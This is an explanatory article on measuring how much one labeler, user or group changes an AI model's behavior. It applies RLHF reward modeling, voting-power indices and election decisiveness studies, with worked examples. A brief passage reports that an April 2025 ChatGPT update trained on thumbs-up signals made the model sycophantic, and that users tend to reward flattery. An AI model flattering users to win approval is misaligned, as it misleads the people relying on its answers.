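# Measuring whether one person's input changes an AI model's behavior: voting power, data values and influence functions

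## How people's input reaches a model and what being pivotal means

A person's influence on an AI model is the difference between how the model behaves and how it would have behaved if that person had given different input or none. Companies that build chatbots collect such input on a large scale. They pay people to judge the chatbot's answers, they record users' ratings, and some have asked the public what rules the chatbot should follow. It is hard to tell whether any one person changes the result, because developers pool many people's input before they train a model on it. Political scientists and economists have long studied a similar problem for voters, and statisticians have studied it for single data points. Researchers now apply both bodies of work to machine learning.

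### Three routes into a model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pre-trained model from Meta received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, stray search terms and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, and much of people's input enters at this stage.

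Some of people's input comes from labelers (also called annotators), whom a developer pays or asks to judge model outputs for training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Even so, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The workforce has since grown. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Language models now also make some of the comparisons between outputs, and according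 to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

It is not always clear how much a labeler's judgment is their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' judgments to new cases, labelers who give independent evidence about some fact, and labelers who have authority because they represent the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT's labelers in the first group, partly because OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If labelers are extending the designers' judgments, the person who writes their instructions may well have more influence than any single labeler.

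Users supply input while they use the product by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers side by side. Some developers train models directly on such signals, while others give them a smaller role. OpenAI has said that its update of April 25, 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training, and that this may have been one of several changes that together made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on the Meta AI chatbot, also describes direct training on user signals. Researchers used one million examples to train a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction, and they combined its scores with those of a model trained on annotators' comparisons and a third model for safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users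 tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so its developers used such signals only as additional scores for ranking sampled answers.

Users also supply prompts. Most of those used for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 from any one user account, which limits how much a single heavy user can contribute.

Members of the public can take part through consultations, in which a developer asks what principles a model should follow. One way to use the responses is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. A language model receives a list of written principles and judges which of two answers fits them better, and these judgments replace labelers' comparisons. In the collective version of the method, as Coyne explains, an outside body, rather than the designers, writes the principles. A model may apply a citizen's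 suggestion to a great many comparisons if it makes the final list, but the suggestion may have no effect at all if the developer leaves it out.

### From comparisons to behavior

The standard procedure for using labelers' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the InstructGPT version, labelers first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. OpenAI used these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a given prompt.

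The link between comparisons and scores is a statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Suppose 100 labelers compare A and B, and 75 prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the scores fit the data best when A's is 1.10 higher than B's. Putting 1.10 into the formula gives back 0.75, and a difference of zero gives one half.

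A real reward model computes each answer's score instead of storing it. The model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts its internal values so that the answers labelers chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Each comparison has a penalty, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), and the goal of training is the lowest average penalty over the whole dataset. In the example, each of the 75 labelers in the majority contributes a penalty of 0.29 and each of the 25 in the minority contributes 1.39. Because all the scores come from the same internal values, one person's comparison on one prompt can also shift the scores of answers to other prompts.

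Fitting the scores merges one person's judgment with everyone else's. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call this procedure implicit voting. However, it averages the penalties of people who disagree, and an average need not behave like a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent projects do take a vote, reducing the labels to a majority verdict before they fit the scores.

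In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues show that, ideally, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β controls how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely at the start. If A scored 1.10 higher than B, its new probability would be 75% with β at 1 and 96% with β at 3. So the same 100 judgments can leave the model with a mild tendency or a nearly fixed habit, depending on the β the developer picks.

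Developers usually go through these stages more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process in which they keep updating the comparisons, reward models and safety policies.

### Outcome functions and pivotal people

The basic terms are easier to define with a much smaller case, in which Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether a model should answer a certain question. The model answers if at least two say yes and otherwise declines. Suppose each of them will say yes if they take part.

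An outcome function, v(S), gives the model's behavior when only the people in group S supply input. If 1 means the model answers and 0 means it declines, v(S) is 0 when S has fewer than two people and 1 when it has two or three. A person's marginal contribution to a group is the change in the outcome when that person joins, or v(S with the person) minus v(S). For Chloe there are four cases, one for each group she could join, including the empty group.

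| Who has already said yes | Outcome without Chloe | Outcome with Chloe | Chloe's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chloe is pivotal in the two middle rows because, with everyone else's input held fixed, changing hers would change the outcome. In the bottom row she gets the outcome she wanted, but she would have had it anyway. The same is true of Ana and Ben when all three say yes, so none of them is pivotal, even though no one else gave input.

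The result of the vote and first place in a ranking are both threshold outcomes, which flip between options at a cutoff. The score difference in the Bradley-Terry example is a graded outcome, which can change by small amounts. If one of the 25 labelers who preferred B switches to A, the fitted difference rises from 1.10 to 1.15, but A stays ahead. Nearly everyone can make a small marginal contribution to a graded outcome, and it makes sense to call someone pivotal only after choosing a cutoff.

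For three voters, the outcome function has eight entries, one for each possible group, and is easy to write out in full. For a trained model, each entry would in principle require retraining the model on that group's input alone, and forty labelers form more than a trillion possible groups. Nobody can compute the full function for a real model, so every practical measure uses part of it or an approximation.

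### Four choices behind any measure

Two people can study the same model and the same labeler and get different figures without either making a mistake, because they made different choices on the following points.

An analyst can vary a single comparison, everything one person supplied, or everything a group supplied. These differ greatly in size. If 40 contractors had split the 33,000 InstructGPT prompts evenly, each would have ranked about 800 sets of answers, or roughly 5,000 to 30,000 pairwise comparisons. A Meta user who leaves one reaction supplies one example in a million. The result also depends on whether the analyst withdraws the input or reverses it, since reversing a comparison takes support from one answer and gives it to the other.

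Whether one person's input is pivotal depends on what everyone else does. Chloe is never pivotal if Ana and Ben always vote alike, and always pivotal if they always split. An analyst can hold the others' input fixed as it was, consider all the ways they might have voted (as the power indices of voting theory do), or estimate from data how they tend to judge. Holding everything else fixed can be unrealistic in commercial labeling, because a firm that loses a labeler will probably hire another and give them the same instructions, so the departure may have almost no net effect.

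A change in behavior could mean a shift in a reward score, a shift in the probability of some answer, a switch from answering to declining, or a change in average performance on a test. The choice of measure matters, as an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues shows. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of labelers in the missing group, against 72.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on. By this measure, leaving out a whole group lowers accuracy on its preferences by less than three percentage points. But this is an average over many prompts, so the group's data could still decide how the model handles a few contested questions, which may be the ones the group cares about.

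**One training run or many.** Training usually involves random starting values and a random ordering of the data, so two runs on identical input produce somewhat different models. The question of why a particular released model declines a question is about one run, while the question of what a labeler's input tends to do is about an average over many runs, most of which nobody will carry out. Repeated rounds of data collection complicate both questions, because a comparison made in an early round can affect the model whose answers other labelers compare later. Lambert mentions 14 such rounds for Meta's Llama 2.

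### Three annotation firms

All four choices affect the following case. A developer must decide whether its model should answer a borderline medical question, such as whether a patient who missed a dose of medicine may take two doses at once. It buys labels, each either "answer" or "decline", from three annotation firms. Of every 100 labels, firm A supplies 49, firm B 49 and firm C 2.

Each firm has one guideline for questions of this kind, and all its labelers follow it, so a firm's labels all favor the same side. This is a simplification, since the InstructGPT labelers shared a set of instructions and still disagreed on more than a quarter of their comparisons. But firms write guidelines to make their labelers interchangeable, and the example assumes that they fully succeed.

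The setup does not specify which side each guideline favors. It also does not specify whether the developer follows the majority of the 100 labels or fits a reward model to them. Either way, firm C supplies one label in fifty.

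## Power as a property of the voting rule

Suppose the developer in the three-firm example follows the majority, so that the model answers if at least 51 of the 100 labels favor answering. Firms A and B together supply 98 labels, and either of them together with C supplies 51. Any two firms that agree can therefore decide whether the model answers, and no firm can decide it alone. Firm C, with 2 labels, has as much power as firm A, with 49. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, uses nearly the same numbers (weights of 49, 48 and 2 and a quota of 50) and warns that voting power is typically not proportional to voting weight.

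This conclusion holds whichever side each firm's guideline favors. This kind of power is a priori, meaning an analyst computes it from the decision rule alone and ignores what people are likely to want.

### The case for judging a rule in advance

The best argument for ignoring people's opinions when studying their influence is that a voting rule usually outlasts the questions people had in mind when they adopted it. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this approach to Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist who wrote about it in 1946, when the United Nations was new. Penrose assumed that voters choose at random, and admitted in 1952 that this does not fit the facts as people usually see them. But he argued that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter".

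John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, came to the same idea in the 1960s without knowing of Penrose's work. The US Supreme Court had ruled that everyone's vote should be worth as nearly the same as possible, and Banzhaf asked whether legislatures with weighted votes could meet that standard. Such a standard has to hold for bills that nobody has written yet. Banzhaf reasoned that all combinations of votes are equally possible in advance, so "any objective measure of voting power must treat them as equally significant".

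In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index, based on game theory. They wrote that any other scheme for assigning power in a committee "leads to logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover argue that this claim is false, because the proof behind it applies to a much wider class of games than voting rules.

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) defines a priori power as the potential influence a voter has "by virtue of the rule". Its example is Luxembourg's vote in the council of ministers of what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. Even so,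 if every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would have been on the winning side half the time. The voting rule shows that Luxembourg had no power, but a record of how often it was on the winning side would not have shown this.

They also describe a thought experiment that puts a price on a vote. You will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't. You know the council's voting rule but nothing about its members, and one of them offers to sell you a vote. In the three-firm case, with "answer" treated as passing, the chance of passing is one half, so your expected gain is zero. If you control firm C's labels, you need only one of the other two firms to agree. The chance of that is three quarters, which raises your expected gain to £500,000. Controlling firm A's labels instead would be worth the same to you.

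The argument's weak point is the step from knowing nothing about the voters to treating every combination of votes as equally likely. In 1965 Banzhaf denied making any assumption about which combinations were likely, but as Felsenthal and Machover point out, without one there is no reason to count them all equally. Real voters do not behave like fair coins, and their chances of being pivotal can be very different when estimated from voting records. Napel accepts that a priori power may help little in predicting a particular vote, since shared interests and friendships can matter more than the rule. A priori power is more useful for choosing a rule or working out which voters would gain and lose from changing one.

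### Two indices and three firms

For a yes-or-no vote, the outcome function v(S) is 1 if the proposal passes when only the members of S vote yes, and 0 if it fails. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure for voter i, one of n voters, is

ψ_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. There are 2^(n−1) such groups, and the term in brackets is 1 when i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. The measure is therefore the chance that i is pivotal when every other voter decides by a fair coin flip.

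For firm C there are four groups to check. If neither of the other firms favors answering, C's labels raise the total from 0 to 2, which is too few. If only A or only B favors it, they raise the total from 49 to 51, and C is pivotal. If both favor it, the total is already 98, which is enough without C. Firm C is therefore pivotal in two of the four cases, so its power is 1/2. Firm A is also pivotal in two of its four cases: when only B favors answering (49 becomes 98) and when only C does (2 becomes 51). The same is true of B, so A and B each have power 1/2 as well.

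The Shapley-Shubik index is based on the order in which voters join the yes side. It is the share of all possible orders in which voter i turns a losing group into a winning one:

φ_i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here s is the number of voters in S, n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three firms can join in six orders. The second firm to join always completes the majority, and each firm comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

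The two indices do not always agree. Suppose the developer buys one more label from firm A and one fewer from firm C, so that the firms supply 50, 49 and 1. Together, A and B now have 99 labels and A and C have 51, but B and C have only 50, one short of the quota. The model cannot answer unless A agrees. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 describe the same rule, because the same groups win. Firm A is pivotal if at least one of the other firms favors answering, while B or C is pivotal only if A favors answering and the remaining firm does not.

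| Labels from A, B and C | Penrose-Banzhaf | Normalized to sum to 1 | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Firm B's power falls by half on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, although B supplies as many labels as before. Firm A does even better on the Shapley-Shubik index because the two formulas weight groups differently. With three voters, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure weights every group of other voters at 1/4. The Shapley-Shubik index weights the empty group and the pair of other voters at 1/3 each, and each single voter at 1/6. Only firm A can turn a losing pair into a winning group, and that case has the heavier weight of 1/3.

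The formulas reflect two different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish influence over the outcome from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to measure influence, while Felsenthal and Machover take the expected share to be Shapley and Shubik's subject. The orders in which voters join make more sense on the second view. Napel explains that the most enthusiastic voters presumably join first, so the one who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those it needs and can demand concessions.

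Labelers normally have no prize to divide and no proposal to bargain over. Napel recommends the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for yes-or-no votes on proposals from an outsider who does not adjust them to the voters' wishes. Labeling tasks fit that description fairly well.

Even that measure can mislead once an analyst normalizes it into shares of the total. Suppose a model answers only if three labelers all approve. Each labeler is pivotal when the other two approve, which has a probability of 1/4, and each has a third of the total power. If the developer adds a fourth labeler but still requires only three approvals, each original labeler's chance of being pivotal rises to 3/8, yet their share of the total falls to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against using normalized figures to compare different rules.

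### The square-root law

Under simple majority rule, one can work out how fast a voter's power shrinks as the number of voters grows. Take an odd number of voters, n = 2k + 1. One of them is pivotal only if the other 2k split evenly. Their coin flips can fall in 2^(2k) equally likely ways, and (2k)! / (k! × k!) of these have exactly k votes on each side. The chance of being pivotal is therefore

(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2^(2k)).

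With three voters, k is 1 and the chance is 2/4, which matches the result for the three firms. For large m, Stirling's formula approximates m! as √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. When k is large, the top of the fraction is therefore about √(4πk) × (2k/e)^(2k), and k! × k! is about 2πk × (k/e)^(2k). The factors (k/e)^(2k) and 2^(2k) cancel, leaving √(4πk) / (2πk), or 1/√(πk). Since k is about half of n, the chance is close to √(2/(πn)), so it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters.

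If 1,001 labelers vote on whether a model should answer a question, k is 500 and each labeler's power is about 0.025, or one chance in 40. Each labeler has this much power with less than a thousandth of the votes because the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips is typically within about 16 of 500. That leaves only a few dozen likely results, and an even split is the most likely. With 1,000,001 labelers, about a thousand times as many, each one's power is about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250, which is smaller by a factor of only about 32.

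The Shapley-Shubik index for the same 1,001 labelers is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, because the shares must be equal and sum to 1. The voting rule is the same, so the 25-fold gap is due entirely to assumptions about the voters. Napel mentions that the index can be derived without bargaining by assuming that all voters say yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On most questions the voters then lean clearly to one side, so an even split is rare. Labelers who share instructions may well resemble these voters more than they resemble 1,001 separate coins. Felsenthal and Machover object that assuming a shared probability treats voters as clones, so the result is not truly a priori.

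Penrose used the square-root law to propose a voting system for a world assembly. If each nation's delegate votes with the majority of its citizens, a citizen of a large nation is less likely to be pivotal at home than a citizen of a small one. To make up for this, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the nation's population. By the same reasoning, if two annotation firms each polled their labelers and reported the majority view, the firm with 400 labelers should have twice the power of the firm with 100.

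This recommendation also assumes that people vote by coin flip. Napel considers opinions that lie along a scale, where people in the same group tend to think alike and each group's opinions vary independently of the others'. Power should then be proportional to population itself. This second model is probably more realistic for annotation firms with their own guidelines.

### AI systems that take votes

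Majority-voted labels are the simplest case in which the indices apply exactly to AI. If three labelers judge the same answer and the developer keeps the majority verdict, each has a Penrose-Banzhaf power of 1/2 over that verdict. With five labelers, each has 3/8. This power covers a single entry in the training data, and a labeler who decides that entry may still have no noticeable effect on the finished model. The figures also leave out the people who design the vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that a small number of decision-makers usually settle which labels to use and how to collect them, though people outside the labeling workforce may have views on both.

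Models also vote in an ensemble, a set of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) whose votes together determine one output. A forest of 50 decision trees has more than a quadrillion possible sub-ensembles, too many to check one by one. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) avoid this in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* by counting only how many classifiers vote each way, because classifiers that vote the same way are interchangeable.

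They score a group of classifiers 1 if its majority is correct on a test example, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if it is wrong or empty. With two categories, n₊ correct classifiers and n₋ incorrect ones, the exact Banzhaf values are

- [C(n, n₋) + 1] / 2^n for each correct classifier,
- −[C(n, n₊) − 1] / 2^n for each incorrect classifier,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of three classifiers are correct, each of those two has a value of (3 + 1)/8 = 1/2, and the incorrect one has −(3 − 1)/8 = −1/4. Averaging over test examples gives a value for each classifier as a whole. The authors also derive exact Shapley values, as well as slower methods for more than two categories.

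On two-category tasks, the calculation took less than a second even for the largest datasets, where methods based on random sampling took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds. The precise voting rule affected how classifiers were ranked. Sarpe and colleagues compared their rankings with those from an older method for weighted majority votes, and the agreement ranged from close to none, or even negative, to nearly complete, depending on the dataset.

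They also tested the values on 22 ways of phrasing a prompt for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each phrasing had one vote on what an image showed. Keeping only the phrasings with the highest values worked at least as well as keeping the most accurate ones, and the best selections generally had fewer than 22 phrasings.

These values measure how much each classifier contributes to correct answers, so the analyst needs to know those answers, and a classifier that tips the vote toward an error has a negative value. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of voting power, by contrast, is the same whichever outcome a voter brings about. The voters here are models, so the calculation includes a person's influence only if a model represents that person.

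### Voting on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system in which models represent people. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from donors such as shops to organizations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of them received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more evenly and reduce the dispatchers' workload.

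The 23 participants were three of the nonprofit's staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organizations. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions over a year. Nearly all the participants were white, and none were clients who receive the food. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organizations to speak for the clients' interests.

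Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "which of these two organizations should get the donation?" The organizations differed in travel time, local poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and several other factors. The researchers used each person's answers to fit a model that gave every factor a weight. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of those who finished the study, ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already proposed fitting models to people's answers to moral dilemmas and letting the models vote.

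When a donation comes in, each of the 23 models ranks all the eligible organizations, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are m organizations, a model's first choice receives m − 1 points, its second m − 2, and so on down to zero. All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average they assigned 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes evenly among its members, a staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100 and a donor's had fewer than two. The system shows the 12 highest-scoring organizations to a human dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

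If only two organizations were eligible, the Borda count would be a weighted majority vote, and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure would apply directly. With these weights, the measure is about 0.44 for each staff member's model and 0.05 for each donor's.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all, was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. Under the algorithm, the less-favored half of the organizations would have received about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighborhoods would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the more even distribution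 would not have required longer trips.

These results come from a simulation that compares the algorithm with the dispatchers, so they cannot show that the participants' views caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so part of the gain may come from considering every eligible organization, whereas a busy dispatcher might return to a familiar one. A single participant's influence would be easy to test, because the rule is known and the models already exist. An analyst could remove that participant's model, rerun the 1,760 decisions without any retraining, and count how often a different organization comes first.

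A more serious problem is that the model may not vote as the person would. On 50 new questions, the fitted models matched between 56% and 94% of their participants' choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of such projects, objects that a fitted model captures someone's values at only one time. The views people express can also depend on how they are asked. One staff member favored poorer areas when writing a rule but gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs. This person eventually picked the fitted model, but an exact power index for that model would not determine which set of views the model ought to represent.

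Similar votes could take place in larger systems. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) discusses AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and suggests that those models could make collective decisions by Borda count. It also suggests paying contributors according to their Shapley values. The paper does not put collective governance into practice.

### What the indices need

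Both indices require a rule that gives the outcome for every possible combination of votes. The three firms have such a rule, and so does the food-donation system until a dispatcher takes over. Most AI training has no such rule, because a developer has to retrain the model to find out how it would behave with a different group's input.

The standard indices also require yes-or-no votes and a yes-or-no outcome, but labelers may be able to skip a question or mark two answers as equally good. Felsenthal and Machover found that the literature on voting power had almost always treated abstaining as voting no, even though an abstention by a permanent member of the UN Security Council does not block a resolution. The definition of "pivotal" extends fairly easily to a third option, but the coin flip is harder to replace because, as Napel points out, there is no obvious reason to think abstaining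 is as likely as voting yes or no. Treating every possible ranking as equally likely would be even harder to defend in the food-donation system, where there are hundreds of organizations to rank.

A graded outcome such as a reward score raises a further problem, because it has no quota. Firm C has as much power as firm A only because 51 labels are enough and 49 are not. If the developer instead fits a score to all 100 labels without a cutoff, that reason for treating the firms as equals no longer applies.

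## Power as the measured chance of casting the deciding vote

In the three-firm example, firm C's 2 labels matter only when firms A and B take opposite sides. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives C a power of 1/2 because it treats A's and B's votes as coin flips, which differ half the time. If A's and B's guidelines conflict on one question in ten, C's chance of casting the deciding vote is 0.1. This chance, based on how the others actually tend to vote, is C's empirical decisiveness. Political scientists have estimated the same quantity for elections, where it is usually much smaller than it would be if votes were coin flips.

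### Testing the coin-flip model on elections

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, treat the coin-flip model as a testable claim about elections. If voters flipped coins, the typical winning margin, as a share of all votes, would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, the two sides would typically finish about a tenth of a percentage point apart, but large elections are rarely that close.

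In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) fitted a curve of the form c × n^α, where n is the number of voters, to the margin in every state in the US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. α would be −0.5 if votes were coin flips and zero if the number of voters made no difference. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. Larger states have slightly closer elections, but the effect is much weaker than the coin-flip model predicts.

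The 2004 paper repeats the test for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, excluding races where the loser got less than 10% of the vote. In every case α was closer to zero than to −0.5. Gelman and colleagues conclude that a voter's chance of being pivotal falls roughly as 1/n, or perhaps as n^−0.9, rather than as 1/√n.

The researchers attribute this to voters reacting to the same events. A recession or a scandal moves many votes in the same direction, and such swings do not cancel out in a larger electorate. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have been about a sixth as variable as Vermont's, but it was not noticeably less variable. In a simulation, the researchers shifted each year's national vote to an even split and assigned congressional districts to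 states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and α came out at −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value.

Labelers who share instructions probably swing together, as voters do. In a model from the 2002 paper, voters sit at the ends of a branching tree, and each branch takes the view of the branch above it, with a small fixed probability of flipping. With two branches at every split, a 5% chance of flipping gives the −0.16 seen in the presidential data. Gelman and colleagues warn against taking the model too seriously as a description of voters. But it may be a reasonable rough description of a labeling workforce, where instructions pass from a developer through firms and team leaders, and a misreading near the top affects everyone below.

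### Where 1/n comes from

Let n be the number of other voters, and let f be a curve showing how likely each share of yes votes is, scaled so that the area under it is 1. The possible shares are 1/n apart, so the chance of an exact tie is roughly the area of a strip of width 1/n at one half:

P(pivotal) ≈ f(1/2) / n.

If the yes share has the same distribution in large and small groups, its density at one half, f(1/2), is constant, and the chance of casting the deciding vote falls as 1/n. If each voter instead flips a fair coin, the density curve becomes narrower and taller as the group grows. The standard deviation of the yes share is then 1/(2√n), so f(1/2) is √(2n/π). Dividing by n gives the square-root law, √(2/(πn)).

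Real vote shares do not keep narrowing because opinion differs from question to question. Suppose every voter says yes with probability p, and p varies between questions. Then

variance of the yes share = variance of p + (average of p(1 − p)) / n.

The term divided by n comes from individual chance and shrinks toward zero as the group grows, while the variance of p stays the same. With 1,000 voters, individual chance contributes a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so even modest differences between questions outweigh it.

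The formula also works with forecasts. Suppose a forecast for an election with 10,000 voters gives one party 52%, with a standard error of three points. The height of the normal curve at one half is then 10.6, so each voter has about one chance in 940 of being pivotal. (The 2004 paper uses this example but misprints the result as 1.84/n.)

A cutoff may be blurred by recounts in an election or by a developer having someone review close results. An appendix to the 2004 paper shows that this makes little difference to a vote's power as long as the blurred range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the vote. If the chance of a yes outcome rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a range of 20 votes, one vote changes that chance by only 1/20, but there are 20 times as many counts at which it matters.

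The 1/n rule also changes Penrose's advice on weights. An annotation firm with 400 labelers should have four times the power of a firm with 100, instead of twice as much. With the exponent of 0.9, it should have about 3.5 times as much.

### One labeler among 1,001

Suppose 1,001 labelers vote on whether a model should answer a question. One of them is pivotal if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 say yes. If each says yes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

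C(1000, 500) × p^500 × (1 − p)^500.

The result depends heavily on what an analyst assumes about p.

| Assumption about the other 1,000 labelers | Chance that one labeler is pivotal |
|---|---|
| Each flips a fair coin | 0.025 |
| Support is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% | 0.001 |
| Each independently says yes with probability 55% | 0.00017 |
| Each independently says yes with probability 60% | 3 in 100 billion |
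| Support is around 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.0012 |

If every level of support is equally likely, so are all 1,001 possible counts of yes votes. The chance of a tie is therefore 1/1,001, which is also each voter's Shapley-Shubik index.

The chance is so small in the 60% case because the total of many independent votes almost always lands near its average. About 600 labelers will say yes, with a standard deviation of 15, so a count of 500 is more than six standard deviations away. Moving from 50% to 60% lowers p(1 − p) in the formula only from 0.25 to 0.24, but that 4% reduction compounds 500 times. The last row of the table has the same average support but assumes the analyst is unsure of it by five points, which makes the chance tens of millions of times higher.

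*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) points out that Banzhaf and the philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model of independent voters but assumed different levels of support. Banzhaf set support at exactly 50%, while Brennan set it slightly away from 50%. For an electorate the size of the US one in 2004, support of 50.5% makes the chance of a deciding vote about 1 in 10^2659. Under Brennan's version, a large election should practically never come down to a single vote, but in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one district.

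Ord also derives a lower bound that needs very little modeling. It assumes that the curve of likely vote shares has a single peak, so on at least one side of an even split, the curve never falls as it approaches the center. That side contains about n/2 possible counts, and their total probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning, p_u. Since the count at the center is at least as likely as the average count on that side, the chance of a tie is at least 2p_u/n. For 1,001 labelers and an underdog with a 10% chance of winning, the bound is one in 5,000.

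The bound is of little use when the result is almost certain in advance. Gelman (2024) notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, yet the chance of a tie in the state is far below one in 20 million. A labeler who judges whether a chatbot should insult its users is probably in a similar position.

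### Estimating the chance from labels

An analyst can avoid much of this guesswork if several people judged each pair of answers and the dataset records who they were. For a small panel, the analyst removes one labeler's vote from each question and counts how often the remaining votes tie.

In a panel of three, a labeler casts the deciding vote when the other two disagree, so the agreement rate between labelers is enough to estimate each one's power. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed about 27% of the time. On a panel of three such people, each would cast the deciding vote on about 27% of questions, compared with 50% if they voted by coin flip.

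With 1,001 labelers, the same agreement rate is compatible with very different chances of casting the deciding vote. Suppose they split 84 to 16 on every question. Two labelers chosen at random then agree 73% of the time, and the chance that one labeler is pivotal is less than 1 in 10^130. Now suppose they are unanimous on 46% of questions and each flips a coin on the rest. Two labelers still agree 73% of the time, but each is pivotal on about 1.4% of questions. The chance of being pivotal depends on how many questions divide the labelers almost evenly, which an average agreement rate does not measure.

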